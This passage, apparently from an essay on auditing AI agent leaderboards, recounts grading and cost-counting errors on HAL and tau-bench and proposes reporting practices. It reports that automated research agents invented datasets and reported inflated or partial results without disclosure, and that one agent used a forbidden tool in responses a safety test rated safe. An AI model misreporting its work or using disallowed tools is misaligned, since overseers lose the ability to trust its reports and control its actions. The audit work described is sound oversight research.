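*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) is the closest measured example of what such an audit can find. It covers two leaderboards, including the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a group at Princeton. HAL's founding paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describes a shared harness meant to eliminate common implementation bugs, tested on 21,730 agent runs. Liu recomputed parts of HAL's tables from its published logs, without running any agent.

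The main finding comes from TAU-bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models under two scaffolds, meaning the code that turns a model into an agent. The Tool-Calling scaffold was built for this benchmark, and the Generalist was built for many. On the 41 tasks that involve the reservation database, the Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower overall and lower with eight of the nine models. A reader might reasonably have concluded that making an agent general-purpose greatly reduces its accuracy.

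The grader caused that gap. TAU-bench grades an attempt, or episode, only if the agent uses a tool that closes the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist usually sent a closing message and quit. The simulated customer usually didn't answer that message with the stop signal, so the grader never ran, and HAL stored the episode with a score of zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

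Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in the benchmark's own environment and applied its own grading rule to every episode. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the gap. Here are five of the nine models:

| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
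| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The two scaffolds swapped ranks only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But across all 27 archived runs of the two scaffolds, grading every episode reversed the order of 48 of the 351 pairs of runs, or about one in seven. Each model's Generalist score is based on only 40 to 82 episodes, so many of those reversals are between close scores. Liu relies on the overall direction of the change rather than the order of individual models.

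The corrected scores aren't a clean measure of ability either. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up, where the benchmark passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. The gains on these tasks seem real, because each of the 23 newly passing episodes contains the required change. *Benchmark*, a page on HAL's website, also warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in their grading or instructions.

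Neither the arithmetic test nor a repeat of the measurement would have caught the error. Before the correction, the 26 accuracy scores in HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* table were all multiples of 2%, as expected for 50 tasks, because the ungraded episodes had stayed in the denominator as failures. Every row was also marked as reproduced by the HAL team, but reproducing a result with the same grader reproduces the grader's errors. The table listed each agent's cost and number of runs, but not how many episodes the grader had scored.

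This is partial grading, not a mix of smoke tests and full runs. The agents had finished their work and only the grades were missing, so Liu could repair the scores from the logs. Missing grades counted as zero, so the error could only lower a score. A smoke score can be too high or too low, and correcting it usually takes a new run. The figure of 48 in 351 therefore can't be used to estimate how many pairs would be in the wrong order in a table with smoke tests.

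The HAL case resembles a mixed leaderboard in how the error stayed hidden. One column held scores based on different fractions of the protocol, and the incomplete scores were mostly in one kind of row. The software raised no error, and all the scores looked plausible. In both cases, adding a measure of completeness to each row would reveal the problem. For HAL this is the fraction graded, and for a mixed leaderboard it is the steps and items completed.

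### Costs, logs and re-grading

Liu found two more errors in HAL. Its cost column counted a model call and the wrapper around it as separate calls. This exactly doubled the reported token use in 70 of 134 runs and left 46 unaffected. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 but had cost $74.99. The error depended on the scaffold and the model's provider, so it could change the order of rows by cost, which doubling every row would not have done. If two ways of computing a total differ by a factor of exactly two, an auditor should suspect double counting.

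The other error affects anyone who recomputes scores from logs. The grader finds the correct end state by running the reference solution in the same environment the agent used, and the environment adds those actions to the agent's record. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record contained a complete correct solution.

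Liu used these stray actions to work out which episodes the grader had reached. The first version of the audit looked for them only at the end of a record, so it missed 73 Generalist episodes that had them in the middle. Liu published a correction two months later. Audits can have bugs, which is a good reason to publish their code and keep the original logs.

A common repair is to score old outputs again with the current grader. Liu tested this on τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench, and found three quite different outcomes:

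| Test | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Grader fixes, announced with a warning that scores were not comparable | 4 of 136 pairs reversed, and one model rose from ninth to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | New grading criteria for 14 of 50 tasks, listed without such a warning | 77 of 800 results changed, scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points, and two models changed places |
| Telecom | The re-grading program failed to recognize the agent's name in four files | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

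In the telecom case, the program rebuilt the environment without the tools the recorded agent had used. Each replayed call to those tools failed with a warning, but the program still printed a score. A re-grading program should stop when too many replayed calls give a different result from the original. It should also reproduce a known score first. Liu's own setup did so on the banking test, scoring 0.2474 against an official 24.74%.

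Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. By October 7, the maintainers had reproduced them and added notes to the leaderboard warning that the costs are too high by uneven amounts, that the Generalist's scores are a lower bound, and that users should remove the grader's actions before analyzing the logs. But they did not change the published numbers or archives. As of early November, the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom problem was still waiting for approval.

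Liu proposes five practices:

- Print the graded fraction beside each score, for example "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%".
- Count each model call once in the cost, and print the ratio between the total over all log entries and the total over top-level entries.
- Mark every logged action with who made it: the agent, the simulated user or the grader.
- Record the grader version with each score, and publish what changes when a new version scores old runs.
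- Put a list of known errors inside the archive, so that people who download it get the corrections too.

For a leaderboard of training runs, the first would become something like "accuracy 0.844, 32 of 2,000 items, 3,000 of 3,000 steps". Liu examined only two leaderboards, which is weak evidence that such errors are common elsewhere. But finding these errors took only a few days, and both projects were unusually careful and open.

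### Runs that failed or never counted

Missing runs are a wider problem. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing AI agents. None of them showed how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped beside the main score. In 31 cases the code dropped failures without any visible count, in 11 it folded them into the score, and in nine it logged them somewhere else. (One repository counts twice because it handles two kinds of test differently.)

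Masters and colleagues then rescored published outputs, changing only the reporting rule, which turns outputs into a score. The biggest change was 20.9 percentage points, on a set of data science competitions. The pass rate was 34.2% when every submission above the human median counted as a pass, and 13.3% when only gold medals counted. It's not surprising that these rules give different results, but if a table gives only a "pass rate", readers can't tell which rule was used.

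On τ-bench, the choice of scoring rule moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One rule checks the final state of the database, and another compares the agent's actions with a reference list. Scores differed much less on simpler tests, where independent scoring programs were 0.6 points apart on HumanEval, which tests short programs, and 1.0 point apart on GPQA, a set of science questions.

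Missing answers alone can change the gap between two scores. Two agents built on the same version of GPT-4o were tested on 500 software tasks, and one submitted no answer on 50 of them while the other submitted none on 4. Their scores were 15.6 points apart when missing answers counted as failures and 13.3 points apart when those tasks were left out. Either rule may be defensible, but the same rule has to apply to every row.

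Hu and colleagues found a published score that depended on whether crashed cases were counted. The method TraceRCA had crashed on 17 of 90 cases, and its reported accuracy of 0.66 matches their results only if those cases are left out. Over all 90 cases, its accuracy was 0.533. The arithmetic test would have missed this, because 48 out of 73 and 59 out of 90 both round to 0.66. To three decimals, the reported score would have been 0.658, which is impossible with 90 cases.

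Some failed runs still produce output, so counting missing results won't find them. When Hu and colleagues ran the method CausalRCA with a newer version of one software library, it hit an error, caught it, and returned the input columns in their original order as its list of suspected causes. This happened in all 30 test cases with the newer version and in none of 30 with the older one. A duplicated column name in 50 of one application's 125 input tables made CIRCA fail in the same way, and removing the duplicates raised its accuracy on that application from 0.432 to 0.672. Comparing each method's output with the order of its input revealed both faults. On other leaderboards, the equivalent check is to search for outputs that match a default value or an unmodified template.

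Hu and colleagues found that the most damaging choices were the hardest to see. Reading the other version of the input tables changed the sign of 5 of 12 comparisons between published methods, while dropping failed cases changed only 1 of 71 in the most affected benchmark. They therefore recommend first checking what the program actually read and whether its outputs are real, and then checking denominators and weights.

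### How much the logs reveal

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much logs and code help an auditor. They gave an AI judge research projects by two automated systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Half the projects had a given fault, such as training on test data or choosing which result to report by its test score. The judge was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. Even then, it wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the fault. The researchers had inserted some of the faults by hand.

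Their experiments also revealed smoke tests presented as results. In one run, Agent Laboratory made up its own dataset. According to its log, this was for faster training or prototyping, but the paper it wrote didn't mention that the dataset was made up. In another run, it tested on only part of the data and didn't disclose that either.

Luo and colleagues could spot some of these cases because they had secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a perfect model should score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs and 97.48% in another, and the logs showed that it had used smaller or invented datasets. A known ceiling is another easy test for a leaderboard, but it catches only scores that are too high. Agent Laboratory reported 66% on a dataset it had invented, which looked normal because it was below the 70% ceiling.

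VeriLoop, a tool described by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), automates some of this checking. It searches the logs for every decimal number in a report and scans the code for suspicious patterns, such as a result typed directly into a print command. An AI auditor then reads the files. The team tested VeriLoop on 16 finished projects, seven of them defective. They had planted the defects in five, and the other two contained real mistakes by agents.

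| Check | Planted defects found | Genuine mistakes found | False alarms on 9 sound projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 5 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI's Codex | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 |

The table overstates how well the automatic checks worked. The only real mistake they found was a wrong sales total, and they would have blocked that project anyway because they failed to recognize 28 harmless numbers in different units. They missed a program that divided the errors within each segment of the data by the size of the whole dataset. The program ran without warnings and logged the wrong results, so the report matched the logs.

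For the same reason, number tracing alone can't find a smoke test. The 0.84375 in the example above really is in candidate A's log. A useful version for leaderboards would look up the score and then read the number of steps and test items from the same log.

The test was also small, and Yang and colleagues could see these 16 projects when they finished writing the automatic checks. On 18 new projects, the checks wrongly flagged 2 of 289 numbers, but none of those projects had a defect, so the checks' ability to catch new defects remains unmeasured. The tool was also applied to seven showcase papers by another automated research system. In three of them, it found a total of 25 table entries that were missing from the released logs or higher than the logged values.

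All the AI auditors found every planted defect, but one of them missed a genuine mistake in every attempt. Planted smoke rows call for similar caution, because a pipeline that rejects an obvious, well-labeled smoke test may still accept a real one that entered the table in a way nobody anticipated.

### Publishing the correction

If only the corrected table is published, people who used the old one have to work out for themselves what changed. τ²-bench published before-and-after tables for its banking scores, and later put the results of versions 1 and 2 on separate tabs with a warning not to compare them. After repairing faulty tasks in its test of command-line agents, Terminal-Bench (2026) charted old and new scores for the same pairs of agent and model. The largest gain was 12.1%, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

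For a mixed leaderboard, each row should list its old and new scores and places, the steps and items used for each score, and a short reason for any change. Rows removed from the ranking should stay visible outside it, since people may have cited them. The announcement should also give the number of reversed and undecided pairs, and Kendall's tau if readers want a single figure.

When one comparison matters most, a single line can give most of what a reader needs. Hu and colleagues suggest including the average lead with its interval, the number of systems on which it holds, the worst result, the share of valid outputs and the input data. In one of their examples, RCD leads BARO by 0.135 on average, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.300. It leads on three of four systems and trails by 0.154 on the fourth. A reader who saw only the average might have picked RCD for a system like the fourth.

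### When the logs are gone

Many tables can't be audited this way. Hu and colleagues could check the released files of 21 out of 23 papers on finding the causes of software failures. None of the 21 had released enough to recompute all the main comparisons without rerunning the methods. Seven included individual results for at least one method, but in three of those, the results covered only one demonstration case.

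Without logs, an auditor can still rule out some rows as full runs. The arithmetic test needs only the score and the size of the test set. Job schedulers and cloud bills often keep running times after the training logs have gone, and if a full run takes an hour, a seven-minute job was not a full run. Saved models sometimes store their step count. These checks can't prove that a row came from a full run, because a score from 100 easy items may pass all of them.

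If the code, data and settings survive, the auditor can rerun the candidate, but the new score won't show how the old one was produced. Even a rerun may be impossible for agents that depend on a commercial model. Luo and colleagues had to replace one of The AI Scientist v2's models because its provider had withdrawn it. Masters and colleagues point out that tools and software libraries also change, and that long agent runs are expensive to repeat, so a lost record of an agent's run usually can't be recovered.

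They propose publishing each score with a "rollout card", which contains the full record of the runs, the rule that produced the score and a list of what that rule left out. With old records, researchers can investigate questions that nobody asked at the time. In one public release, Masters and colleagues found that the agent had used a forbidden tool in 1,002 of the 4,855 responses whose text a safety test had rated safe. If the release had contained only the safety scores, no one could have found this without repeating the experiment.

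If nobody can establish whether a row came from a smoke test or a full run, the auditor should remove it from the ranking and label it "unknown". Guessing from the row's description or score is risky, because a lucky smoke test can look identical to a good full run.

Re-sorting also can't undo the decisions that a loop made while the table was wrong. In the invented results file at the start, an audit would put the wrongly discarded change back on top, but every later experiment had built on the smoke-tested change. The auditor should list all the candidates that lost to a smoke score and give the most promising ones a full run. The logs can't supply results for the experiments that would have followed from those candidates, because the loop never ran them.
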